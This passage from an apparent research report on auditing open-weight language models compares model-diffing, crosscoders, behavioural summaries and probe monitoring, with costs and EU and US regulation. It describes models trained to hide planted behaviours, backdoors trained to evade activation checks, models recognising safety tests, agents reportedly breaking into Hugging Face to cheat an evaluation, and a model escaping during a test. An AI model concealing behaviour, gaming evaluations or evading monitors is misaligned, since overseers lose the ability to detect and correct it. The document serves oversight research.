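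This is a good example of an "unknown unknown" that was found without internal comparison. It also shows why auditors should test the exact version that people use. When CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4, it used DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproduced one of the company's own benchmark results to rule out configuration errors.

The crawler looks only for refusals, so it would miss a model that answers every question but gives biased or dangerous answers. It also relies on prefilling, which most popular commercial services, including OpenAI's, don't allow. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can still use the method, because they can write the start of the model's answers themselves.

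### Asking a language model to describe the differences

A more general approach is to collect two models' answers to ordinary prompts and have a third model describe how they differ. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compared this approach with one that uses a sparse autoencoder, giving both methods the same answers to 1,000 real user prompts.

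In the first method, a language model lists the differences between each pair of answers, a program groups similar differences, and the language model summarises each group as a hypothesis, such as "model A gives more dangerous advice". In the second, a separate "reader" model processes the answers, and an autoencoder trained on the reader shows which features are active more often on one model's answers than on the other's. A language model then turns these features into hypotheses.

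Kempf and colleagues tested the hypotheses on 500 new prompts:

frequency = answer pairs where the hypothesis applies / all answer pairs

accuracy = answer pairs where it picks the right model / answer pairs where it applies

The first test used a Qwen model that had become broadly misaligned after training on risky financial advice. Both methods detected the harmful advice. The hypothesis that the model gave such advice applied to 17 of the 500 pairs (3.4%) and was correct for all 17. Only the summaries showed that the fine-tuned model's answers were much shorter, averaging 68 tokens instead of 496.

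The two methods also did about equally well on two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Both detected that the newer version used more tables, which a manual check confirmed (13.9% of answers, up from 0.7%). The summaries described this as presenting organised information, while the autoencoder method described it as using more "|" and "-" characters.

Both methods failed to detect that a Gemma model from an earlier study had learned in training to assume its user was a woman. They did detect real side effects of the training, such as shorter and occasionally broken answers. None of the collected answers stated the assumption, and few of the prompts were likely to elicit it. Kempf and colleagues think that access to the model's internals could plausibly have revealed it, but they didn't test this.

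The study shows that a simple summary describes differences in text about as well as a list of features does. It did not test whether internal comparison works better than summaries, because the autoencoder processed the activations of the reader model, not those of the two models under comparison. Both methods therefore had only the answers to work with.

*Hodoscope* (2026) extends this kind of comparison to agents. It summarises each action an agent takes, places similar summaries close together on a map, and highlights areas where one group of models appears more often than another. A person then reviews the actions in those areas. The approach assumes that misbehaviour usually differs between models, so, like a crosscoder, it can miss a fault that all the models share.

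### Auditing models with a planted behaviour

The most direct way to compare methods is to hide a behaviour in a model and see which tools help an investigator find it. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) did this in *AuditBench* with 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or a secret loyalty to a country. They planted the behaviour in some versions by training on example conversations, and in others by training on documents that described it. They then trained every model not to admit to its behaviour, using one of two methods.

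The investigator was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the model under investigation and use one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, excluding tool output, it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran it 16 times on each model with each tool.

| Extra tool | Reads or changes activations | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | no | 35.5% |
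| A helper model writes many texts for the target to continue | no | 58.0% |
| A helper model sets up many chats in which the target writes the user's next message | no | 53.2% |
| A helper model prefills many of the target's answers | no | 51.6% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated auditor | no | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | yes | 22.3% |

The three best tools all worked by prompting. The helper model was essential, since the same techniques without it did no better than ordinary chat. Tools also differed in what they found. Ordinary chat identified a model's concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs but its excessive deference to users in only 17, while Petri's summaries led to correct identification in 37 and 41 runs, respectively. An auditor would therefore do better to combine tools than to repeat one.

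Tools that used internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. They made almost no difference on models that had learned from conversations. Sparse autoencoders helped little on any type of model. Sheshadri and colleagues found that even when a tool produced useful evidence, the agent sometimes ignored it, couldn't separate it from noise, or failed to turn it into the right guess. A more capable agent might get more out of the same tools.

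Minder, Slocum and colleagues got nearly the opposite result with narrowly fine-tuned models, where an agent with activation differences did far better than one that could only send prompts. A likely reason is that their agent was given the differences between the audited model's activations and the original model's, while the AuditBench tools examined only the audited model. An autoencoder that lists the 50 strongest features at each token will mostly list things that any Llama model represents, and subtracting the original Llama's activations would have removed much of this. AuditBench is therefore weak evidence about comparing two models, though it is good evidence about reading one model's internals.

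The models also differed in how hard their planted behaviours were to detect. Ordinary chat made up half of the training data for the AuditBench models that learned from conversations. In tests by Minder and colleagues, mixing in an equal amount of unrelated text was enough to make the activation-difference method fail. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) argues more generally that how easily researchers can interpret a planted behaviour depends strongly on how they trained the model. A method's high success rate can therefore be due as much to easy models as to the method itself.

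It is even harder to say which approach is best because their scores can't be compared. According to *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), researchers who compare weights usually measure how many triggered inputs they catch at a fixed rate of false alarms, while those who compare activations usually grade an agent's description of the whole model. The paper also describes Diff Mining, which runs a model and its fine-tuned version on generic text and lists the tokens whose probability fine-tuning most often increases. This method uses only output probabilities, so it needs less access than internal comparison but more than reading answers.

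### The argument for looking inside

Supporters of internal comparison argue that behavioural tests find only what somebody thought to test for. This is true of fixed benchmarks, one of which badly misled Perplexity, but not of all behavioural methods. The crawler found refusals in a version that Perplexity believed was clean, and the language model summaries found changes in Gemini that Google had not documented.

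Crosscoder findings don't yet show that comparing internal features works better than behavioural testing. Jiralerspong and Bricken expected the Party features, and Rager and colleagues had found similar refusals in another DeepSeek model nine months earlier. The copyright feature in gpt-oss-20b surprised Jiralerspong and Bricken, but asking both models for song lyrics would also have revealed the difference.

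Somebody would have had to think of asking for copyrighted text, though, and a random sample of prompts might not have included enough such requests. If one user request in 1,000 asks for copyrighted text, a random sample of 1,000 has a 63% chance of containing at least one, and a single example would probably be too little for the summary method to detect a pattern. The crosscoder was trained on 100 million tokens of text, and nobody had to generate or judge answers. This breadth is a better argument for internal comparison than the claim that behavioural methods can't find surprises. But it helps only if the relevant feature is active on that text and somebody recognises from the feature's label that it matters.

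A model's internals could also reveal a tendency that hasn't yet affected its answers. The Gemma model's assumption about its user is a plausible example, though untested. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) gives some direct evidence. Its method looks for inputs on which a suspect model's activations are unusual. Some models with a planted trigger began to misbehave only several tokens into their answers, but their activations were already unusual at the last token of the prompt. The trigger still had to be among the inputs tested, and the method ranks suspicious inputs without explaining what is wrong with them. The signal was much weaker for censorship than for planted backdoors.

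Another argument is that a model that behaves well only because it has detected a test would pass any behavioural evaluation it can recognise. The news aggregator AIAIAI.FYI, on its *AI safety* page, summarises a report in The Decoder that OpenAI's newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI called for auditing techniques that go beyond reading the model's written reasoning.

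It is less clear that internal comparison solves the problem. A crosscoder records activations while a model reads existing text, so the model has no test questions to answer strategically. But if the model misbehaves only when the context suggests it is unmonitored, the features responsible may be inactive on that text too. Auditors also confirm suspicious features by steering the model and reading its answers, which is itself a behavioural test. Anthropic has used model diffing to track test recognition in Claude Sonnet 4.5, but detecting that a model recognises tests is easier than finding out what it would do if it didn't recognise them.

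No head-to-head study used a model that behaved well because it recognised a test, so none settles whether internal comparison finds what behavioural tests miss. The AuditBench models came closest because they had learned not to confess, though prompting was still the method that worked best on them. They had not learned to stop the behaviour itself when tested, which would be a much harder case.

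A model might also learn to hide its internals. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* tested this by training a backdoored model to keep its activations close to the reference model's. This consistently weakened the backdoor, which suggests a trade-off between hiding a backdoor and keeping it effective. The test covered only one backdoor, involving Harry Potter, so it is weak evidence about what a determined attacker could do with a different one.

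### Which method to use first

An auditor checking for a known risk or capability should start with a benchmark, which gives a score that people can compare across developers. Internal comparison can't replace this. The auditor should run the benchmark in every relevant language, on the version of the model that people download.

A crawler is a better starting point than a fixed list for finding what a model refuses to discuss. If the auditor has no particular suspicion about a new release, they can collect answers from it and the reference model and have a language model summarise the differences. This takes about 1,000 prompts, or more if rare requests are a concern.

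The main exception to starting with behavioural tests is a derivative model whose parent is available. In that case, the auditor can first compare the two models' average activations, because this takes little compute and clearly beat prompting on narrow fine-tunes. If this reveals nothing, the auditor can try the prompting tools that did best in AuditBench before training a dictionary.

A DFC makes sense for an important release from a different developer once behavioural comparison has stopped producing new leads. The features it finds are hypotheses to test with prompts. If a feature concerns copyright, for example, the auditor should ask both models for copyrighted text before spending time on steering, since the difference may be plain from the answers.

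## Shared tools and the cost of covering many releases

A team that wants to try a DFC on a new release can start with the code that Jiralerspong and Bricken released for training both DFCs and standard crosscoders. The team still has to record activations, train the crosscoder and label the features, and another team examining the same model would have to repeat all three steps. Screening many releases would take much less work if teams shared the results of these steps as well as the code.

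### What already exists

Most published tools deal with one model at a time. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope 2 is a set of sparse autoencoders for the Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Llama Scope has 256 autoencoders for Llama 3.1 8B, and Qwen-Scope covers models in the Qwen family. In *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model*, the interpretability company Goodfire announced two public autoencoders for the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 and described them as the first for any model of that size.

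An autoencoder for Gemma doesn't work on Qwen's activations, so these dictionaries can't replace a crosscoder. They are more useful for derivative models, because an auditor can run a fine-tuned Gemma 3 model's activations through the original model's dictionary without training a new one. When a DFC marks a feature as unique to Gemma, the auditor can also look for a similar feature in Gemma Scope 2 as an independent check.

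Neuronpedia is a website for browsing such dictionaries. It shows the text that most strongly activates each feature, along with an automatically generated label, and lets people steer some models in the browser. To support comparisons between models, a site like this would also need to show each feature's exclusivity score and the number of training runs it appeared in.

Researchers can study models too large for their own machines through NNsight and NDIF. NNsight is a Python library for reading and changing activations. NDIF (the National Deep Inference Fabric) is an American research service that hosts large open-weight models and runs users' NNsight code on them. Goodfire launched a similar commercial service, Ember, with models such as Llama 3.3 70B. Remote access suits steering tests on a few hundred prompts but is less practical for training a dictionary, because 100 million activations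 from one layer of an 8-billion-parameter model take up about 0.8 terabytes.

SAEBench, a benchmark for dictionaries, scores sparse autoencoders on eight measures. It found that better reconstruction scores didn't reliably mean better performance on practical tasks. But it tests dictionaries for single models, so it can't show how many of the real differences between two models a DFC finds. Jiralerspong and Bricken's artificial models test this, though with data much easier than real activations. A stronger benchmark would use pairs of real models from different developers, plant behaviours in one model of each pair, and hide the answers from whoever runs the method.

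A toolkit could include a quick way to choose which releases deserve a full comparison. Jiralerspong and Bricken cite several older methods that reduce the difference between two models to a single number, for instance by measuring how similar their predictions are. These methods work across architectures, but without identifying what differs. A very large difference between a model presented as a light fine-tune and its declared parent would still be a good reason to examine the model.

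### The gap to the largest models

Published dictionaries cover small models far better than large ones. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Baseten's *How to build a day-0 API for Kimi K3*. That is about four times as many as DeepSeek-R1 and 100 times as many as the largest Gemma 3 model. At four bits per parameter, its weights alone would take up 1.4 terabytes, the memory of 18 Nvidia H100s, the data-centre GPUs Jiralerspong and Bricken used.

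Coverage of different developers' models also doesn't match how widely the models are used. Gemma 3 has dictionaries at every size, but the Hub has nearly twice as many Qwen derivatives as Google ones.

Autoencoders can be trained even on very large models. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes training one on Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model with a trillion parameters. The hard part was recording the activations. To run such a model quickly, Goodfire needed an inference server, software that serves many requests at once. These servers cut long texts into pieces, mix tokens from different texts in the same batch and divide the model between several GPUs, so it isn't obvious which text an activation belongs to.

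Goodfire modified SGLang, an open-source inference server. The new version copies each activation to a spare area of GPU memory, moves it off the GPU in the background, then works out which text and position it came from. It makes the copy just after a layer's feedforward part, by which point the server has combined the partial results from eight GPUs.

Goodfire collected activations for 3 billion tokens from a single layer, which came to about 33 terabytes after compression. Each eight-GPU machine processed 14,000 tokens per second, so ten machines finished in six hours, or about 480 GPU-hours. The post shows some of the features and the results of steering with them, but doesn't offer the autoencoder or the modified server for download, so another team would have to repeat both the engineering and the run.

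### What one comparison costs

For each comparison, Jiralerspong and Bricken used about 96 H100-hours, 72 to collect activations and 24 to train one crosscoder. They also sent a language model about 500,000 queries, nearly four for each of the 131,072 features, to label the features and check the labels. These figures are for models with 8 billion to 20 billion parameters.

The number of comparisons depends on the design. Among n models there are

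n(n − 1) / 2

pairs, so comparing every pair of 100 models takes 4,950 comparisons and about 475,000 GPU-hours. Comparing 99 of them with a single reference model takes about 9,500.

*Position* (Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues, 2025) estimates the cost of a different project using Amazon's on-demand rates. Its figures imply a price of $12.29 per GPU-hour, which is probably more than a large buyer would pay. At that price, one comparison costs about $1,200 in computing, the single-reference design $117,000 and the full set of pairs $5.8 million.

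Labelling could easily cost more than the computing. At one cent per query, 500,000 queries would cost $5,000, four times as much. Most of that money would go on shared features, which make up 90% of the dictionary. An auditor who labelled only the reserved features would need about 50,000 queries, but would have no labels for the shared features if a later question concerned them.

Even $1,200 is too much for routine uploads. The Hub gains roughly 2,500 models a day, and processing them at 96 GPU-hours each would take 10,000 GPUs running around the clock. The average activation difference is the only method described so far that could come close to covering this many uploads. It needs 50,000 tokens instead of 100 million, which at the same rate takes about two GPU-minutes per upload. Four GPUs could handle the daily uploads, not counting the time to download and load the models. That would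 probably take longer than the measurement itself. The method works mainly on narrow fine-tunes, so most models on the Hub would get only a shallow check.

For the largest models, the cost is harder to estimate. Goodfire says that useful autoencoders for small models need tens of millions of tokens, while one for Kimi K2 Thinking needs billions. Suppose two models of that size each need 3 billion tokens. Recording them at Goodfire's speed would take about 950 GPU-hours. If the cost of training a crosscoder rises in proportion to the number of tokens and the size of the activations, then for activations as wide as DeepSeek-R1's it would be

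24 × 30 × 1.75 = 1,260 GPU-hours

where 30 is the increase in tokens and 1.75 the increase in width. The total is about 2,200 GPU-hours, or $27,000, and that assumes the dictionary stays at 131,072 features, which is probably too few for a trillion-parameter model. This is affordable for a few important releases a year. It would be a small cost for any company that can train such a model.

### Recording each model once

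In the simplest design, the reference model processes the same text 99 times. Storing its activations avoids this. If each model accounts for half of the 72 hours in a comparison, recording activations once for each of 100 models takes 3,600 GPU-hours, and each comparison then adds only the 24 hours of training.

| Design for 100 models | Comparisons | GPU-hours without storage | GPU-hours with storage |
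|---|---|---|---|
| Every pair | 4,950 | 475,200 | 122,400 |
| One reference model | 99 | 9,504 | 5,976 |
| Three reference models | 294 | 28,224 | 10,656 |

An organisation could use the GPU-hours saved by storing activations to repeat the training. Jiralerspong and Bricken found several features in only some of their runs, so one run per model isn't enough. With stored activations, three runs for each of the 99 comparisons would take about 10,700 GPU-hours, not much more than a single run of each would take without storage.

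The 3,600 hours could probably fall a lot further. At Goodfire's speed, 100 million tokens would take about 16 GPU-hours on Kimi K2 Thinking, compared with 36 per model in the DFC experiments, even though Kimi has more than 100 times as many parameters as Qwen3-8B. These figures aren't directly comparable, because Kimi uses only some of its parameters for each token and Goodfire doesn't name its GPUs. But they suggest that software, which everyone could share, accounts for much of the GPU time.

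Storage is manageable for small models. If each activation has 4,096 two-byte entries, 100 million activations take 0.82 terabytes, so storing one layer from each of 100 models would take 82 terabytes. Recording 30 layers from each model, to avoid guessing which ones to pair, would take about 2.5 petabytes.

The shared files would have to keep more data than any single comparison needs. When two models' tokenisers split the text differently, the alignment program discards some activations, and which ones it discards depends on the other model. The files therefore have to keep the activation for every token, with its position in the original text. They should also include the chat markers, which Jiralerspong and Bricken skipped. The rescaling that puts two models' activations on the same scale also depends on the pair, so it has to wait until training.

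### Which models to use as references

Using a single reference model keeps costs low, but the results then depend heavily on which model is chosen. Any flaw that it shares with a new release will not appear as a difference, and its own peculiarities can make an ordinary release look unusual. If the reference were gpt-oss-20b, every model that tried to answer a request for song lyrics might seem to lack a safeguard, even though gpt-oss is the unusual one. With three references, an auditor could see that the new release differs from gpt-oss but resembles the other two. According to the table, using three references costs less than twice as much as using one, once the activations are stored.

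No current model is the best reference in every way. Qwen has the most derivatives, and Gemma's published dictionaries are better. Ai2, an American non-profit research institute, publishes its models' post-training data and code, which Goodfire used to trace behaviour back to the training examples responsible for it. An auditor who finds a surprising feature in an Ai2 model can look for its cause in that data, which is impossible with Qwen or Llama. But this only helps to explain the reference model, and auditors' questions are usually about the new release.

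Grouping models by family can also reduce the compute needed. Suppose the 100 models belong to ten families of ten. An auditor could compare the ten base models with each other, which takes 45 DFCs, and use subtraction to compare the other 90 models with their own bases. With stored activations, the DFC part takes 360 GPU-hours for recording and 1,080 for training, a quarter of the GPU-hours for the single-reference design. This approach depends on knowing the models' lineages, and a wrong declaration of descent could put a model in the wrong family. Subtraction would also be a weaker check than a DFC for any of the 90 models that had a lot of further training.

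Someone could instead fix the dictionary and attach each new model to it, as Ognev and colleagues did when they added Hunyuan-1.8B to a dictionary trained on four other models. Every feature would keep its number and label, so each new model would require almost no labelling. But a fixed dictionary has no feature for a concept that appears only in the new model. This design is good for tracking known features across many releases but poor for finding unknown ones, which is what a DFC is for.

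A small model might also stand in for a large one. Upadhyay and colleagues, who work at an AI company called Martian, propose that the largest developers release "analog" models with 0.5% to 5% as many parameters as the original. Each analog would be trained on the same data with the same objectives, then distilled from the original. For Kimi K3 that means 14 billion to 140 billion parameters, and at the lower end an auditor could run a DFC at roughly today's cost. Upadhyay and colleagues estimate that an 8-billion-parameter analog would cost $92,759 to make and publish. Kimi K3's analog would have to be larger and more expensive, because 8 billion is 0.3% of its parameter count, below the proposed 0.5% minimum.

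The best evidence for the proposal is an experiment in which other researchers planted a backdoor in small models and made a steering vector that suppressed it in a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters. After conversion, the vector also reduced the backdoor's success rate from nearly 100% to under 5% in a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. This shows transfer between developers, but the researchers knew what the backdoor was, and the largest model was six times the size of the smallest. The proposal needs transfer between models that differ in size by a factor of 20 to 200. It also needs the large model's unknown behaviours to appear in the small analog, but behaviours that emerge only with scale would not appear there. Finding no problem in an analog would therefore be weak evidence that the original has none.

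### Text samples and feature labels

Stored activations can be compared only if every model has processed the same text. A common sample should fill the gaps in the text mixture from the DFC experiments by adding other languages, code and agent transcripts. It should also include answers generated by the models. In Goodfire's approach, the model generates its answers first and the recording software later processes them as existing text, which is much faster than recording during generation.

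The sample will need to change as people discover gaps in it. Adding to it takes less compute than replacing it. At the rate in the DFC experiments, an extra 10 million tokens would take 3.6 GPU-hours per model, or 360 GPU-hours for 100 models.

If the whole sample is public, a developer with something to hide could train its model to have ordinary activations on exactly those texts. Auditors could keep part of the sample private and check whether the model's activations look different on the two parts. They would then have to record the activations on the private part themselves instead of relying on files from the developer.

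Labels need similar care. A feature number such as 48,213 can't be interpreted unless the record also identifies the dictionary and the exact version of each model, including any quantisation. After retraining, the same number would refer to something unrelated. The record should also name the language model that wrote the label and include the instructions it received, because a newer model may describe the same passages differently, and the old one may no longer be available to check.

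Storing the label separately from the evidence would also help. If "ChatGPT identity" replaced Claude's original label for the gpt-oss-20b feature, a later reader could not tell that the new name rests on a weak steering test. Software developers keep every version of a file with a note about who changed it and why, and the same practice would work for labels.

### False alarms in large numbers

Human review time may be a tighter limit than GPUs. Claude flagged 1,063 features in the two DFC comparisons, an average of about 530 each. At the same rate, 99 comparisons would produce more than 52,000 flagged features. If a reviewer spent ten minutes on each feature, the work would take one person about five years, and most of that time would go to features that yield no useful findings.

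Reviewing only the features reserved for the new release would roughly halve the work. But it would miss any safeguards that the reference model has and the new release lacks, which could be the most important difference.

Reviewers can save more work by not reviewing the same feature twice. If every release is compared with the same reference model, that model's peculiarities should appear in many comparisons, and a decision made in one could apply to the others. The common text sample makes it possible to match features across comparisons, since two features from different DFCs that activate on the same passages are probably the same. If a feature seems exclusive to the new release in 60 of the 99 comparisons, the reference probably lacks something common, and one review can cover all 60. A feature that appears in only one release deserves more attention, although many of these will be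 accidents of training. Repeating the training would help identify the accidents.

The matching can fail because features that are active on almost the same text can differ in their effect on behaviour. A reviewer who dismissed a harmless refusal feature in one model might then automatically dismiss a harmful variant in another. It would be safer to use old decisions only to lower a feature's priority, and to recheck a sample of the dismissed features by steering.

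Quick checks on derivatives have a similar problem. A test that wrongly flags 1% of harmless models would raise about 25 false alarms among 2,500 daily uploads. If five of those uploads had a harmful change and the test caught all of them, reviewers would still see five false alarms for each real one. That might be acceptable if people review the flagged models, but not if the models are removed automatically.

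### Monitoring a hosted model

Goodfire now uses probes to monitor Kimi K3 while it answers customers at Baseten, a company that runs open models for other businesses. Press reports give conflicting figures, so they are a poor basis for judging how well the monitoring works. Goodfire's research and similar work at other companies give a better idea of the method.

Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (September 2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking and probes that detect it in real time. The post presents the July attack on Hugging Face as an extreme example, because OpenAI's agents broke in to work out how they could cheat on an evaluation. The title claims more than a probe can show, since a probe might respond to situations where cheating is easy, such as when the agent can see the scoring program, rather than to the cheating itself. The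 most informative test would use cases where a model had the same opportunity to cheat but did the task honestly.

A probe on activations with 7,168 entries needs about 14,000 arithmetic operations per token, while DeepSeek-R1 uses around 74 billion to process the token. Extracting the activations is harder than running the probe. Goodfire's recording software for Kimi K2 Thinking left out CUDA graphs, a standard optimisation that replays a prepared sequence of GPU instructions, because it mainly speeds up generation and Goodfire only needed the model to process existing text. A live monitor has to work during generation, when leaving out CUDA graphs would slow responses for every customer.

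Long requests are difficult for probes because a few malicious tokens can be hard to detect among 100,000 harmless ones. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a digest of research papers, Google DeepMind found that a standard attention probe missed 88% of attacks hidden in long texts. An improved design missed 3%, even though its training data contained no long texts.

The same digest describes how Google DeepMind and Anthropic each use a probe to score all traffic and pass doubtful cases to a language model, which reads the text. Google DeepMind's probes were at least as accurate as Gemini 2.5 Flash at spotting misuse, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Sending 8% of traffic on to Flash gave fewer errors than having Flash read everything. These results are from the developers' own closed models, so a host would have to confirm them on each open model it serves.

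That could be a lot of work, because Baseten's service on Microsoft's Foundry platform offers Kimi K3, two versions of GLM 5.3 and a DeepSeek model, each with its own activation space. Probes can sometimes be transferred between developers' models, but they lose accuracy and need new thresholds. Time is also short. Baseten offered Kimi K3 on the day of its release, having received the weights from Moonshot in advance. A host with early access could train and test probes before launch, but a host without it would have to delay the launch or run the model unmonitored at first.

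Privacy promises limit what a host can do with an alarm. Baseten says that it stores no prompts or responses on Foundry. A probe can work under that rule, since the host can keep a request's score without keeping the request. But nobody could later read the request to find out whether the alarm was right, so the host would have to block the request or run its second check immediately. The host would also lose the examples it needs to improve the probe.

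### Why a private user can leave the probes out

Goodfire's probes run in software on the host's servers and are not part of Kimi K3. The files that Moonshot publishes contain only the model, so someone who downloads them gets no probe and has nothing to disable. Adding one would take work, since Goodfire found that inference servers such as SGLang don't provide the recording it needed.

A developer could try to build a probe into the model, for example by adding a component that blocks the answer when the probe's score is too high. Anyone with the weights could find this component and delete it, or set its threshold so high that it never acts. Fine-tuning may also unintentionally shift the activations enough to make the threshold wrong.

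Kimi K3's size makes private use more expensive but doesn't prevent it. Three rented machines with eight H100s each could hold the model at four bits per parameter, and at $12.29 per GPU-hour they would cost about $295 an hour. Most individuals would find that too expensive for everyday use, so hosts probably handle most requests to a model this large. A criminal group or a government could easily afford it. Someone without that much money could look for a host that doesn't use probes, or choose a smaller model that runs on a single GPU.

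## What regulators, developers and hosts can do with the findings

Once people have downloaded a model, nobody can make them add probes or install a corrected version. Findings from feature comparisons are therefore most useful to people who still control the model or access to it.

| Actor | Can examine | Can decide | Can enforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Weights, training data and earlier versions | Whether and how to release | Any condition before release, very little afterwards |
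| Hosting platform | Published weights and declared parents | What to label, restrict or remove | Its rules on its own site |
| Company that runs the model | Published weights and its own traffic | Which model and version to use | Conditions on its own service |
| Safety institute | Published weights, and others if the developer agrees | What to test and publish | Nothing directly |
| European Commission | Published weights and documents it demands | Whether a provider has met its legal duties | Fines and restrictions in the EU |

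### Developers before release

A developer can compare a new model with its predecessor before deciding whether to release the weights. It also has the training data and intermediate versions, which outsiders usually lack. If a worrying feature appears between two versions, the developer can check what data the model was trained on between them.

A developer can remove the data responsible for an unwanted feature and retrain the model, or train the finished model not to act on the feature. The second option costs less but is easier to undo after release. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers retest the affected parts of a model after any important change to its data, training methods, architecture or tools. Model diffing could help developers identify those parts.

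A staged release gives outsiders time to do this work too. Z.AI issued its release statement for GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and published the weights three weeks later. Three weeks would probably be long enough to train a DFC on a few eight-GPU machines, and two people could review 530 flagged features, at ten minutes each, in a little over a week.

Developers have less reason to publish what they find. A company that discovers an embarrassing feature can fix it quietly or release the model anyway. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that one company can freely release a model that another would consider too dangerous, and that outsiders can't verify whether either followed its own safety framework.

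### Hosting platforms

Platforms such as Hugging Face and ModelScope can attach a warning to a model and to everything people have built from it. At present, Tse and colleagues note, even a developer's own restrictions on how people may use a model often disappear when someone uploads a derivative.

Suppose a flawed model has 1,000 derivatives on a platform, and 800 of them name it as their parent. The platform can label those 800 automatically. The answer-based lineage test by Nikolic and colleagues found 80% to 90% of real relationships, so it might find 160 to 180 of the other 200. Between 5% and 10% of the relationships it reported were wrong, so roughly 8 to 20 labels would be incorrect. That number would rise if the platform searched millions of unrelated models, so uploaders would need a way to challenge a label.

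The label should also show whether a model was tested for the flaw or only descends from an affected model. Further training may have removed the flaw, so for an untested derivative, "descends from an affected model, not tested" is more accurate than "unsafe".

For more serious findings, a platform can check who is downloading a model or remove it, though someone can upload the same files elsewhere. Tse and colleagues regard platforms and the companies that deploy models as the main points of control left after release.

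### Companies that choose and run models

A company choosing between two models can use a feature comparison to decide what to test. A bank, for example, should investigate a feature for insecure code but has little reason to reject a model over a feature for song lyrics. Companies should test the exact version they plan to run, because quantisation can change a model's behaviour, as it did with Perplexity's R1-1776.

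A company that runs its own copy of a model can also suppress a feature while the model answers customers, without the developer's help. Suppressing a feature can damage other answers, as suppressing the copyright feature did in gpt-oss-20b. The company would have to repeat its tests with the suppression turned on, and again after every update.

These companies also see failures that developers don't, and developers usually learn of them only if the companies report back.

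### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act imposes specific duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models. The European Commission applies this term to models that took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations to train and can generate language, images or video.

A provider that uses a free and open-source licence is exempt from preparing technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model, but it must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The licence must let people use, change and share the model freely, so publishing the weights alone isn't enough for the exemption.

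The exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Providers must evaluate and adversarially test these models, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattacks, whether the weights are open or closed. None of these duties specifically requires comparing internal features, although a provider could include a comparison in its evaluation.

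Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model and order its provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models released before August 2025, such as Qwen3-8B, have until August 2027 to comply.

The Commission's power to demand documents may be its most useful one for following up a feature comparison. Training records might show whether a developer put a behaviour in a model deliberately, which the Commission can't learn from the weights anyone can download. An order to recall the model would be much less effective once people have copies.

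### The gap for modified models

The rules cover very few of the people who modify models. According to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a modifier normally counts as a provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If nobody knows that figure, the limit is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other.

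Suppose a developer trained a model on 10 trillion tokens, and someone fine-tunes all its weights on 10 million tokens of harmful text. Training and fine-tuning use about the same compute per token, so the fine-tuning would need about 3.3 trillion tokens to reach the limit, and it uses less than one 300,000th of that. Abliteration needs almost no training.

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, those who modify a model will become providers only in exceptional circumstances. The Commission set a high threshold to support innovation. But lawyers writing in *Technology's Legal Edge* have seen fine-tuning on fairly small datasets quickly change what an open-weight model can do.

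Even a modifier who passes the limit usually has to document only the change. But if the model has systemic risk, the modifier takes on all the duties for such models and must notify the Commission, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*.

A comparison with the parent model would measure something closer to what regulators care about, since it shows what changed instead of how much compute the change took. But compute has a practical advantage as a legal test because a company can calculate it in advance, whereas two crosscoder runs on the same pair of models can find different features. Regulators could keep the compute limit for deciding who has legal duties and use feature comparisons to choose which derivatives to investigate.

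### Review and guidance in the United States

The Trump administration has a voluntary safety review for new AI models, but little is publicly known about it. According to MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, it apparently excludes open-weight models. He considers it voluntary in name only, because a company that refuses to cooperate could face export controls or other measures. The government hasn't published the review's methods, so outsiders can't tell whether it examines the internals of the models it reviews.

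MacCarthy argues that deciding to publish a model's weights shouldn't exempt it from testing. Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet during a cybersecurity test and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2, which would apparently exempt it from the review.

Reviewers of open-weight models could remove the safeguards themselves and measure what the modified models can do, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. This would answer the objection that testing safeguards is pointless if users can remove them better than MacCarthy's reply, which is that people can remove safeguards from closed models too, for example by fine-tuning them. That reply is only partly convincing, because the developer of a closed model can stop offering fine-tuning or close a customer's account.

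The US government has also published guidance on monitoring AI systems after release, though it creates no duties. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4; Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) lists the problems people described, based on a review of 87 papers and three workshops with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies.

Several of these problems directly affect feature comparisons. Rao and colleagues list poor visibility into model properties as a gap, and cite a growing consensus that rigorous evaluation needs access to a model's internals. They also list a lack of tools for comparing models systematically, although their only evidence is a participant's question about how to assess competing models. Other participants didn't know what to do after monitoring detected an anomaly, or where to report bad model behaviour as opposed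 to an ordinary security flaw.

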